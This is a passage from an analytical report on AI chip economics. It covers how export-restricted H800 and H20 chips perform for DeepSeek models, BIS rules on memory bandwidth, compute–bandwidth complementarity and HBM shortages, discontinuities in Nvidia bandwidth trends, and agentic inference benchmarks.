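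The comparison somewhat favours the H800. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, and utilisation measured against that peak is under 20 per cent. Meta also had to keep eight times as many chips busy. Still, cutting NVLink bandwidth by more than half clearly did not halve training speed. Without a run of the same model on H100s, it is hard to say more precisely how much the cut slowed training.

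For decode, the H800 seems to lose very little. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) collects published results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with V3's design:

| System | Output per GPU (tokens/s) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek on H800s, figure from its blog | 1,850 |
| DeepSeek on H800s, profiling test | 2,325 |
| SGLang on H100s | 2,172 |

The last two both used a batch of 128 but different software, so the H800's small lead means little. Its slower NVLink hardly affects the results because DeepSeek, when serving users, sends all the expert traffic through the network cards, which the export rules did not restrict.

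Those cards also limit how fast each user can receive tokens. Zhao and colleagues consider a system in which every chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. At 50 gigabytes per second, sending the tokens out and returning the results takes 121 microseconds. With two groups of tokens taking turns, each layer takes 242 microseconds and all 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds, so a user can get at most 67 tokens per second. With the 900 gigabytes per second of a GB200 rack, the limit would rise to about 1,200 tokens per second.

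The second figure leaves out the delay on each message. At the 6.8 microseconds per exchange that Erdil used for Nvidia's software, delay would add about 1.7 milliseconds per token and lower the limit to around 400 tokens per second. That is still six times the speed on the slower network. An ordinary H100 cluster also has this slower network.

### What an H20 can do

Eight H20s have the same total memory and memory bandwidth as the eight generic chips in the Llama 3 405B example, but only about an eighth of the arithmetic speed. The arithmetic for one user's token would take 0.35 milliseconds instead of 0.045, but reading the weights would still take 12.7 milliseconds, so a lone user would get about 80 tokens per second on either system. Even with 32 users and short contexts, the arithmetic would take 11 milliseconds and finish while the chips were still reading the weights. However, an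 8,000-token prompt would take 2.8 seconds to process instead of 0.36.

Tests on other chips support the idea that decode doesn't need all of a chip's arithmetic speed. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that Intel's Gaudi 2 roughly matched the H100's decode throughput on Llama 3.1 8B, despite a much lower peak arithmetic speed. This result may not apply to the H20, which has even less arithmetic speed than the Gaudi 2 and becomes limited by it at a batch size below the 64 used in the test.

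*Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) ran a small Llama model on an H800 and got 506 tokens per second with both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so 8-bit arithmetic brought no gain despite having twice the peak speed. The paper concludes that memory was the limit. That may be wrong, because 32-bit numbers gave 547 tokens per second, even though 32-bit weights are twice as long as 16-bit ones and should have taken longer to read. The software may have read the same number of bytes in each case, or fixed overheads may have limited the speed.

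Whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed limits an H20 depends on the model it runs. With 8-bit numbers, the chip's ridge point is about 72 operations per byte, compared with 591 for the H100. For 32 users with long contexts, Davies and colleagues calculated 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek V3. Memory bandwidth would therefore limit Llama on an H20, while arithmetic speed would limit DeepSeek V3.

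The measured H800 results support the same conclusion. Producing 2,325 tokens per second takes 172 trillion operations per second for V3's active weights, not counting attention. This is 9 per cent of an H800's 8-bit peak, but 59 per cent of an H20's. In prefill, DeepSeek's best published result on an H800 is 7,839 input tokens per second per chip, while an H20 running at its full peak could not reach 4,000.

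Training on H20s is possible, but it would take about 14,000 of them to match the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. Connecting them would be easier than connecting 14,000 faster chips, since a slower chip needs less data per second to stay busy. By the formula for gradient exchange, a replica on H20s would need about 1,900 tokens per batch to keep the links from becoming the limit, compared with 13,200 on H100s. The buyer would still have to pay for about seven times as many chips, along with their servers and network.

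Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, though the US government began requiring an export licence on 9 April. Bloomberg, as cited by Verdict, described the chip as suitable for inference and weaker in training. The sales fit that description but are weak evidence for it, because these customers could not legally buy a better Nvidia chip.

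### Skill, model choice and other chips

DeepSeek's results depended on unusual software skill. The team wrote its own communication library and pipeline schedule, and another company with the same chips might have lost much more performance to the slow links. The result also doesn't carry over to every model. V3 needs about a tenth as much training arithmetic per token as Llama 3 405B, and DeepSeek designed V3 with the H800 in mind.

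The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the links between them did. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

Drawing conclusions from the progress of Chinese AI as a whole is riskier, because Chinese developers have not had to rely on the chips made for them. They could keep using H800s bought before the 2023 rule and, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains, rent chips abroad that they could not buy. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about a million H100s, since each draws 700 watts and servers and cooling roughly double that. A strong Chinese model is therefore poor evidence that H20s were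 enough to build it.

### Memory enters the rules

The H20 stayed within a limit on arithmetic speed and was still good at generating text. The US Bureau of Industry and Security began to restrict memory in December 2024, with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). This rule covers stacks of HBM that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that all the HBM then in production exceeded. The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own accelerators, but it did not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could go on selling the H20.

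In April 2025, according to a securities filing by Nvidia, the government began requiring the company to have a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The stated reason was the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308. That summer the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China.

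The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), released in January, set the first published limit on a whole chip's memory bandwidth. BIS now reviews exports to China case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets several other conditions. The bandwidth figure includes HBM, ordinary memory and any traffic to remote memory not counted in the chip's interconnect figure.

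Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits, so one limit would have been enough for today's leading chips. The bandwidth limit matters for chips that Nvidia might design next. Without it, a chip with the B200's 8,000 gigabytes per second could qualify if Nvidia reduced its arithmetic speed, as it did with the H20.

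The rule also caps exports of a product to China at half the amount, measured in TPP, that the company has shipped to American customers. The choice of unit doesn't affect this cap, because it compares sales of the same chip.

BIS returned to a threshold based on arithmetic speed alone in November 2026, when it set out to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million per data centre or group of linked data centres. That is about 760 H100s. TPP is a reasonable unit for training. DeepSeek's cluster of H800s had a TPP of 32 million, so a company just under the new threshold could repeat the V3 run in about five months if it used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did.

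The rule is also meant to restrict the running of advanced models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). TPP is less suitable for that purpose, because a data centre could offer 760 H200s under the same threshold, with 43 per cent more memory bandwidth than 760 H100s.

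## When the slowest-improving input sets the pace

For a single user, eight H20s generate text as fast as eight chips with eight times their arithmetic speed, because memory bandwidth limits both systems. Economists call inputs like arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. People often generalize from such cases that if AI needs arithmetic, memory bandwidth and interconnect together, the one that improves most slowly should eventually determine how fast useful work grows.

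Whether the rule holds depends on how a job combines its inputs, and on whether someone can change the mix.

### Three ways to combine inputs

Suppose each chip's arithmetic speed improves by 40 per cent a year and its memory bandwidth by 20 per cent, which are close to the long-run rates. After ten years, chips would have 28.9 times the arithmetic speed and 6.2 times the bandwidth.

With fixed proportions, each unit of output takes a set amount of both:

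output = min(C/c, M/m)

C and M are the available arithmetic speed and bandwidth, and c and m are the amounts that one unit of output requires. This is the roofline model in another form. If a job starts with the two in balance, its output grows by 20 per cent a year from the first year, and the extra arithmetic speed doesn't increase it. But if a job starts with four times the bandwidth it needs, its output grows by 40 per cent a year for nine years before bandwidth becomes the limit.

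Amdahl's law covers jobs in which arithmetic and data movement take turns instead of overlapping. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part takes up time. If memory takes a share s of the time, and arithmetic and memory become C and M times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s)/C + s/M)

If arithmetic and memory access each take half of a job's time, even infinitely fast arithmetic only doubles the job's speed if memory stays the same. At the assumed rates, the job gets 29 per cent faster in the first year. After ten years it is 10.2 times as fast, memory access takes 82 per cent of the time, and annual growth in speed has dropped below 24 per cent and is still falling towards 20 per cent.

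Economists use a more general formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input makes up for the other:

output = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C and M are again improvements over the starting year, and a is the weight on arithmetic. As σ goes to zero, the formula approaches fixed proportions. At σ = 0.5 it is exactly Amdahl's law. The table uses equal weights.

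| Elasticity σ | Output after ten years | Growth in the tenth year | Growth in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 6.2 times | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 10.2 times | 24% | 20% |
| 1 | 13.4 times | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 15.5 times | 33% | 40% |
| Unlimited | 17.6 times | 36% | 40% |

The slow input sets the long-run pace only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the inputs, is below 1, while the fast input sets it if σ is above 1. Even when σ is 0.5, a forecaster who assumed the slow input's growth rate of 20 per cent a year from the start would underestimate ten years of progress by about 40 per cent.

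Memory bandwidth and the delay between chips are a real example of inputs with σ close to 1. In Erdil's formula for a lone user, the highest speed grows roughly with the cube root of bandwidth and the two-thirds power of the factor by which delay falls. The operator trades one against the other by changing the number of GPUs. If bandwidth rose by 20 per cent a year and the delay never improved, the user's speed would still rise by only about 6 per cent a year.

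All of these formulas assume that a unit of output always needs the same arithmetic and the same bytes, but software can change both. Grouped-query attention cut the size of Llama 3 405B's cache by a factor of 16. At the assumed rates, arithmetic speed takes 18 years to pull ahead of bandwidth by the same factor, so a cut this large can hide the hardware trend for a long time. However, it applies only to cache reads, and nobody can repeat it every year.

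### A fixed chip and a free choice

Chip buyers have to take arithmetic and memory in the proportions the designer chose. By Yuan and Long's figures, enough H100s to provide the 400 gigabytes of memory that DeepSeek-R1 needs can perform about 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while H200s with the same total memory can perform about 2,800 trillion.

Suppose each new chip costs the same as the last and improves at the assumed rates. If a job needs the hardware inputs in fixed proportions and initially uses all of them fully, then after ten years it gets 6.2 times as much work done per dollar, but 79 per cent of the arithmetic capacity is idle.

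Suppose the buyer can purchase arithmetic and bandwidth separately, and that the rates describe how much of each a dollar buys. The price of arithmetic then falls by 28.6 per cent a year and the price of bandwidth by 16.7 per cent. The cost of the job falls by the average of the two, weighted by each input's share of the cost. With equal shares, it falls by 22.6 per cent in the first year.

| Year | Cost of arithmetic | Cost of bandwidth | Total | Bandwidth's share | Fall in cost over the next year |
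|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 | 50% | 22.6% |
| 2 | $25.51 | $34.72 | $60.23 | 58% | 21.7% |
| 5 | $9.30 | $20.09 | $29.39 | 68% | 20.4% |
| 10 | $1.73 | $8.08 | $9.80 | 82% | 18.8% |

This calculation follows Amdahl's law, with dollars in place of seconds. After ten years, a dollar buys 10.2 times as much work, compared with 6.2 times for the fixed chip, because the buyer uses the money saved on arithmetic to buy more bandwidth. Bandwidth still becomes the main constraint, but gradually, and its share of the cost grows as it does.

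Some jobs can also substitute arithmetic for bandwidth while they run, for example through speculative decoding. If the elasticity of substitution within the job were 0.5, a dollar would buy 11.6 times as much work after ten years, and bandwidth's share would reach only 68 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, the share would stay at 50 per cent.

Real chips fall between the two cases. Designers can change the mix with each generation, and the H20 and H100 show how much it can vary, but buyers cannot buy bandwidth separately from the rest of the chip.

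### Memory's share of chip cost

If memory improves more slowly than the other inputs and designers adjust the mix, memory should make up a growing share of a chip's production cost. Epoch AI has estimated these costs for AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and gives the annual totals in its description of its method.

| Component | Share, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 |
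|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Logic (the processor itself) | 14% | 13% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

The ratio of memory spending to logic spending rose from 3.7 to 4.8, or about 16 per cent a year. The free-choice model with rates of 40 and 20 per cent predicts just under 17. The match is partly luck, since with the rounding of the shares alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 23 per cent. If every component's cost were at an extreme of its uncertainty range, memory's share could even have fallen. The increase in memory's share also came mostly from packaging and other parts, while logic's share barely fell.

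It is also unclear how much of the money bought bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the shift to the growing amount of memory on each chip, which rose from 141 gigabytes on Nvidia's H200 to 288 on the B300. But a rack of 72 B300s has about 50 per cent more memory than a rack of 72 B200s and the same total bandwidth, 576 terabytes per second. The extra spending on the B300's memory added room for caches and weights but did not make the memory faster.

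Part of the cost of packaging is also a cost of bandwidth, because packaging provides the dense wiring between the processor and the HBM. Memory and packaging together rose from 71 to 78 per cent, a smaller increase than for memory alone. Epoch AI's estimates leave out network cards, switches and racks, so they cannot show whether interconnect is a slow input.

The data therefore fit the idea that memory and arithmetic are complements, but also several other explanations. To measure the elasticity, a researcher would need separate prices for arithmetic, bandwidth and capacity over many years.

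### Scarcity as a rival explanation

HBM was certainly scarce, and memory's share could also have risen because HBM makers charged more. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about two thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, but only about a tenth of advanced logic production in 2025. A designer who needs more logic can outbid phone makers for existing capacity, but there was hardly anyone left to outbid for HBM.

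Higher prices are a weaker explanation for the rise up to 2025. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the gigabytes on each and by a price for each generation of HBM, so a price rise within a generation would hardly show up in its estimates. In August 2025, the *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) from TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast stable average HBM prices for 2026, and in October TrendForce (2025) expected contract prices to fall. Ma and Patterson did find that HBM became about 35 per cent more expensive from 2023 to 2025, but the designers' spending on it grew 2.6-fold in a single year, so most of that growth must have come from buying more HBM.

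The shortage of 2026 began in ordinary DRAM, the memory in servers and PCs, which is made on the same production lines as HBM. In January, S&P Global (2026) reported forecasts that Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM would rise by 116 per cent that year, while gains for HBM looked far smaller. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains that HBM prices could not keep up because makers set them once a year. From the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory earned more than one of HBM.

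That gave memory makers a reason to produce less HBM. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) describes Korean reports that SK Hynix was slowing its move to HBM4 and shifting capacity to ordinary DRAM. TrendForce estimates that HBM took up 18 per cent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2025 but supplied only 8 per cent of the bits, so it used about two and a half times as much wafer per bit as other DRAM.

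HBM prices are now catching up. TrendForce expects the average to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). In August, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cited analysts who expected a smaller rise, of more than 50 per cent. Besides scarcity, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) mentions the higher cost of making HBM4 as a cause.

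If memory prices rose 122 per cent in one year, while the chips and all other costs stayed as they were in late 2025, memory's share of cost would rise from 63 to 79 per cent. In the free-choice model, technology alone would take about five years to produce the same shift. A few years of cost-share data therefore cannot show whether memory's share rose because its technology improved slowly or because the market was tight.

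The increase is much smaller for buyers of the finished chip. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, so at those average prices its memory would cost about $3,100 more, or 8 per cent of the chip's estimated price of $37,000. Nvidia's profit margin makes up most of the rest of that price. The shortage probably affects AI companies more by limiting how many chips they can get than by raising prices.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) has a more dramatic forecast, in which DRAM and flash memory account for 47 per cent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. It also forecasts that total capital spending will grow by half in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything except memory, including processors and buildings, would fall by 9 per cent, which is hard to believe during a building boom.

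### How chip designers respond

Scarcity and complementarity are compatible explanations, because a shortage could not double the price of HBM if designers could easily switch to designs without it. So far, they have responded by using less capacity.

Nvidia had planned to use stacks of twelve memory layers in Rubin Ultra, its next major chip. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also been evaluating eight-layer stacks since mid-2026. An eight-layer stack holds a third less memory, so the same number of memory dies is enough for 50 per cent more stacks, and for that many more GPUs. The Korean news report *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) says eight-layer stacks cost 10 to 20 per cent more per gigabyte, because every stack needs a base die regardless of its number of layers. Each eight-layer stack would still cost 20 to 27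 per cent less than a twelve-layer one.

TrendForce says that Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is faster memory, with higher shipments second. The number of layers determines memory capacity, while speed depends on whether the new HBM4e generation is ready in time. Nvidia has not settled on a specification, but it seems more willing to give up capacity than bandwidth. This suggests that bandwidth complements a GPU more closely than memory capacity does, at least at current sizes.

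Shortages can also end faster than technology trends do. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited chip production, and the four designers used 98 to 99 per cent of the packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of this work. Within a year, TSMC raised its monthly capacity from about 39,000 wafers to 66,000. The share of capacity the designers used fell to about 84 per cent, and packaging's share of chip cost also fell. The HBM shortage will probably last longer, as Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to continue through 2027. Because the input limiting chip production changed within about a year, one year's bottleneck is weak evidence about the next decade.

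### Whether compute is now the slower input

In May 2026, Epoch AI applied the slowest-input rule to the world's stock of AI chips. It estimated that computing capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and concluded that compute, as the slower of the two, will determine the growth of inference capacity in the long term. That would reverse the usual pattern, in which memory bandwidth grows more slowly than compute.

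If the model and the length of requests stay the same, a job needs arithmetic and memory reads in fixed proportions, so at those rates arithmetic eventually becomes the limit. How soon depends on the job. The ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed rises by about 21 per cent a year. The cached agent request in the Kimi K2.6 example takes 17 milliseconds of arithmetic and 26 of memory reads, so arithmetic would become the limit after a little over two years. For the lone Llama 3 405B user, memory reads take about 280 times as long as arithmetic, and the change would take 30 years.

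The growth rates are doubtful. Compute and bandwidth grew about equally fast when both are measured as running totals, so we can't tell from the data which is improving more slowly.

Even reliable totals would not show which technology is improving more slowly, because they also depend on what people decide to buy. When designers adjust the mix to keep both inputs busy, arithmetic and bandwidth grow at the same rate, and any difference in their prices appears in how designers divide their spending. From 2024 to 2025, designers' spending on HBM rose 2.6-fold and on logic 2.3-fold. Bandwidth may have kept up with compute only because designers paid more for it. By that measure, memory was the slower-improving input, although some of the HBM spending bought capacity rather than bandwidth.

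World totals also treat all chips as one pool. Suppose one chip has two units of arithmetic and one of bandwidth, another has one of arithmetic and two of bandwidth, and each job needs one unit of both. Pooled, the chips would have enough for three jobs, but each can do only one by itself, so together they do two. Operators can recover some of the difference by running prefill on the chip with more arithmetic and decode on the chip with more bandwidth.

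The order could change again in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by only 50 to 60 per cent, so total bandwidth can grow faster than that only if bandwidth per gigabyte also rises. Rubin has 2.75 times the B200's bandwidth, and TrendForce describes its memory capacity as similar to the previous generation's. If HBM4 makes up about half of shipments in 2027, as TrendForce forecasts, and all of it has a similar gain in bandwidth per gigabyte, the bandwidth shipped in a year could grow at most about threefold. The compute added each quarter has lately grown about 2.5-fold a year, which is too close to that limit to tell whether compute or bandwidth will grow more slowly.

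## Smooth trends or generational steps

Annual growth rates can hide jumps, because a single product may bring most of a year's gain. Nvidia's buyers get the same memory bandwidth for about two years, and then a chip with about twice as much. Whether that doubling counts as a jump depends on how fast bandwidth was growing before.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the past rate. That rate is the average between an earlier product and the latest one before the new product. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the new product's gain would have taken at that rate, minus the years that actually passed. In AI Impacts' example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken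 100 years at the past rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

For a measure that grows exponentially,

discontinuity = ln(new value / old value) / ln(1 + past annual growth) − years elapsed

Because of the subtraction, a product that only makes up for a slow period doesn't count as a jump. AI Impacts also requires at least two earlier points, and it reserves the label "robust" for clear departures from an established trend. If the earlier points are few or scattered, a new point off the trend line isn't surprising.

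The test is harder to pass when the trend is fast. At 3 per cent growth a year, a product that arrives two years after the last one needs to be only 43 per cent better to be ten years ahead of the trend. At 30 per cent a year, it needs to be 23 times as good.

### Memory bandwidth by generation

The table applies the test to Nvidia's top data-centre GPU in each generation, using Nvidia's published bandwidths. For each GPU, past growth is measured from the M2090 to the GPU before it.

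| GPU | Year | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Past growth per year | Years of progress | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2090 | 2011 | 177 | | | |
| K40 | 2013 | 288 | | | |
| P100 | 2016 | 732 | 28% | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| V100 | 2017 | 900 | 33% | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| A100 | 2020 | 2,039 | 31% | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 3,350 | 31% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| B200 | 2024 | 8,000 | 31% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 22,000 | 34% | 3.5 | 1.5 |

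For the B200, for example, ln(8,000/3,350) is 0.87 and ln(1.306) is 0.267. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.3 years of progress, which is 1.3 years more than the two that had passed.

No generation comes close to being ten years ahead of the trend. Even at the slower rate that Epoch AI found across many accelerators, a doubling every 4.1 years, Rubin would be four years ahead.

The P100 was the first Nvidia data-centre GPU with HBM. Stacking memory beside the processor was a new technology, but it gave the P100 only 2.5 times the bandwidth of the K40, released three years earlier. The result depends on which chips are in the trend. Nvidia's M40 of 2015 had no more bandwidth than the K40, and including it lowers the estimated past growth rate to 13 per cent a year and raises the P100's discontinuity to almost seven years. AMD had already used HBM in a 2015 gaming card, which had a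 bandwidth of 512 gigabytes per second, 60 per cent more than AMD's best card of 2013.

The last two rows may be the start of a faster trend. Bandwidth has grown by about 60 per cent a year since the H100, and under AI Impacts' rules, two fast steps in a row justify switching to a new growth rate. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that GPU memory bandwidth typically increases two- to threefold per generation, but finds no improvement in memory latency.

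### From 8 chips to 72

Nvidia's scale-up groups had eight GPUs from 2016 to 2022, except for one 16-GPU server in 2018. The GB200 rack has 72. The number of GPUs is a poor measure for this test because it didn't grow over that period, so any later gain would equal an infinite number of years of past growth. A group's combined memory bandwidth works better. Eight P100s had 5.9 terabytes per second, eight H100s had 26.8, and the GB200 rack has 576.

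past growth, 2016–2022 = (26.8 / 5.9)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 29% a year

discontinuity = ln(576 / 26.8) / ln(1.29) − 2 ≈ 10 years

This just reaches the threshold, but only just. With the 31 per cent growth in the table, the answer is 9.5 years.

Faster memory contributed a factor of 2.4 to the step, and the increase from eight chips to 72 contributed a factor of nine, though buyers pay for all 72. Nine servers of eight B200s would have the same total bandwidth, but connecting all 72 chips with fast links lets a single model use all of it without waiting for a slow network. The jump is also specific to Nvidia, because Google had connected thousands of TPUs with fast links years earlier, though each chip was linked only to its neighbours.

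### The Inference Performance Index

Bandwidth and group size matter only for the work they make possible. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li published in November 2026, is meant to measure that work. It estimates how much inference a chip can do on fixed agentic workloads, based on the chip's arithmetic, memory and links.

*Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports inference capacity relative to one GB300, the rack version of Nvidia's B300. An H100 scores about 0.04, so a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, but it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed. A GB300 also has about 1.9 times the inference capacity of a B300, which is the same silicon in groups of eight.

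Dividing 25 by 1.9 gives a factor of 13 between a B300 and an H100, both in groups of eight. No specification improved that much. The B300 has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 3.6 times its memory capacity, and even its 4-bit arithmetic is 7.6 times as fast as the H100's 8-bit arithmetic.

Memory capacity helps to explain how modest gains can multiply, because extra memory all goes to KV caches once the weights fit. Suppose an operator serves coding sessions with 5 gigabytes of cache each, the size worked out earlier for Kimi K2.6 at 142,000 tokens, and every user gets 42 tokens per second. At that speed, eight H100s can read all of their 640 gigabytes in each step, while eight B300s can read 1,528 gigabytes. Counting only memory reads at peak speed, the numbers of sessions are:

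| Size of the weights | Sessions on eight H100s | Sessions on eight B300s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB | 118 | 295 | 2.5 |
| 300 GB | 68 | 245 | 3.6 |
| 500 GB | 28 | 205 | 7.3 |
| 600 GB | 8 | 185 | 23 |
| 700 GB | does not fit | 165 | – |

The same two servers can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 or 23. If a model is too large for the older server, the ratio is undefined until the operator connects several servers, and then the slower links between them also matter.

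Even a 25-fold gain might not pass the ten-year test. The GB300 came out about three years after the H100, so the gain would have to equal 13 years of progress at the earlier rate. This requires the index to have been growing by less than 28 per cent a year until then. From the A100 to the H100, memory bandwidth grew by 28 per cent a year and 16-bit arithmetic speed by almost 80 per cent, so an index that includes both had probably grown faster. AI Impacts also measures each product against the previous record, and Nvidia sold the H200, B200 and GB200 between the H100 and the GB300. Most of the 25-fold gain had arrived before the GB300, which has 50 per cent more memory than the GB200 but the same bandwidth and group size.

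### Three benchmarks

The index is a model, but several organisations have measured how chips perform with agents.

Artificial Analysis released AgentPerf in June 2026. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting targets for output speed and the wait before the first token. The result is reported mainly as agents per megawatt of measured power. According to Forkast, Artificial Analysis developed the benchmark with Nvidia and set up the AMD system itself.

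SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a benchmark that now includes the AgentX sessions. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes the benchmark as a continuously updated test of popular open-source software on hundreds of chips. SemiAnalysis calls it independent and vendor-neutral in *About InferenceX*, though engineers from both Nvidia and AMD contributed to AgentX.

MLPerf Endpoints comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies submit their own results and the consortium verifies them. When Nvidia (2026) published its comparison, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Rubin result.

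| Benchmark | Chips | Model | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPerf | GB300 and H200 | – | Agents per GPU | 41 |
| AgentPerf | GB300 and H200 | – | Agents per megawatt | 24 |
| InferenceX | B300 and H100 | Qwen3.5 397B | Output per dollar | 12 |
| InferenceX | GB300 and H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Output per megawatt | up to 15 |
| InferenceX | GB300 and H200 | Kimi K3 | Output per megawatt | up to 80 |
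| MLPerf Endpoints | Rubin and GB300 | Kimi K3 | Output per kilowatt | 11 |

The AgentPerf ratios come from figures in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, such as 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. Nvidia reports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt for DeepSeek V4 Pro at one of the benchmark's speed targets. The Qwen result is from Quilici and colleagues. Nvidia selected the two "up to" figures from the AgentX data.

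These results support the index's finding that performance on agentic work has risen much more than arithmetic speed. They don't confirm the figure of 25, because almost every row uses a different measure or a different pair of chips. Whether output is measured per chip or per kilowatt alone makes a large difference. In the MLPerf comparison, Rubin produced 28 times as much output per chip as the GB300 but 11 times as much per kilowatt, because each Rubin chip's share of the system's power was about two and a half times as large.

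### User speed

The MLPerf ratio applies at a minimum speed of 50 tokens per second per user, counting the wait for the first token. At that speed, 32 Rubin chips served 1,024 requests and produced about 41,400 tokens per second. The 48 GB300 chips served only 48 requests, one per chip, and produced about 2,200 tokens per second.

The GB300s were therefore near the end of their range, where they got almost none of the benefit of batching. A lower target would have let them serve more requests together. Rubin's total output also differs by a factor of 61 between two results given by Nexithon Technologies. The system produced about 48,900 tokens per second with 1,536 requests, at 32 per user, and 804 with five requests, at 161 per user.

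People who run a benchmark can make the ratio between two chips as large as they like by choosing a speed that the older chip can barely reach. In the February edition of InferenceX, Blackwell's advantage over Hopper, the H100's generation, ranged from 9.7 to 65 times in tokens per dollar, depending on the speed, according to a summary on SemiWiki. Nvidia's headline from the InferenceX data was "up to 50x". Quilici and colleagues found that an H200 serving DeepSeek V4 was competitive with a B200 per dollar when it had few users, but fell behind with many users because it ran out of HBM.

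The benefit of 72-chip groups also depends on user speed. SemiAnalysis compares both the B300 and the GB300 rack with AMD's MI355X on the model GLM 5.3, but at different user speeds. The AMD results can be used to match them roughly. The B300 produces 7,160 tokens per second where the AMD chip produces about 4,400. The GB300 produces 5,558 where the AMD chip produces about 4,300, presumably at nearly the same user speed. The rack is about a fifth worse per chip at that point, but interpolating between the points at slower user speeds puts it about 50 per cent ahead.

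That differs considerably from the index's 1.9. On another model, MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that eight-chip servers performed better per dollar than the racks. They blame software that is too slow at routing requests to the right chips, and a lack of programs well tuned for large groups of chips. The index may be a better estimate of what the racks could do than of what a typical operator gets from them today.

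### Software and model size

New software can change performance as much as a new chip can. Nvidia reports that its engineers cut the cost of serving gpt-oss-120b from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens in two months, at 100 tokens per second per user. The Decoder reports a 2.7-fold gain from Nvidia on DeepSeek-R1 over six months, on unchanged GB300 racks. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimiser made B200s faster than every comparable GB300 system with published results. doubleAI sells the optimiser, so the claim needs some caution, but Nvidia's own results make a twofold or threefold gain from software plausible.

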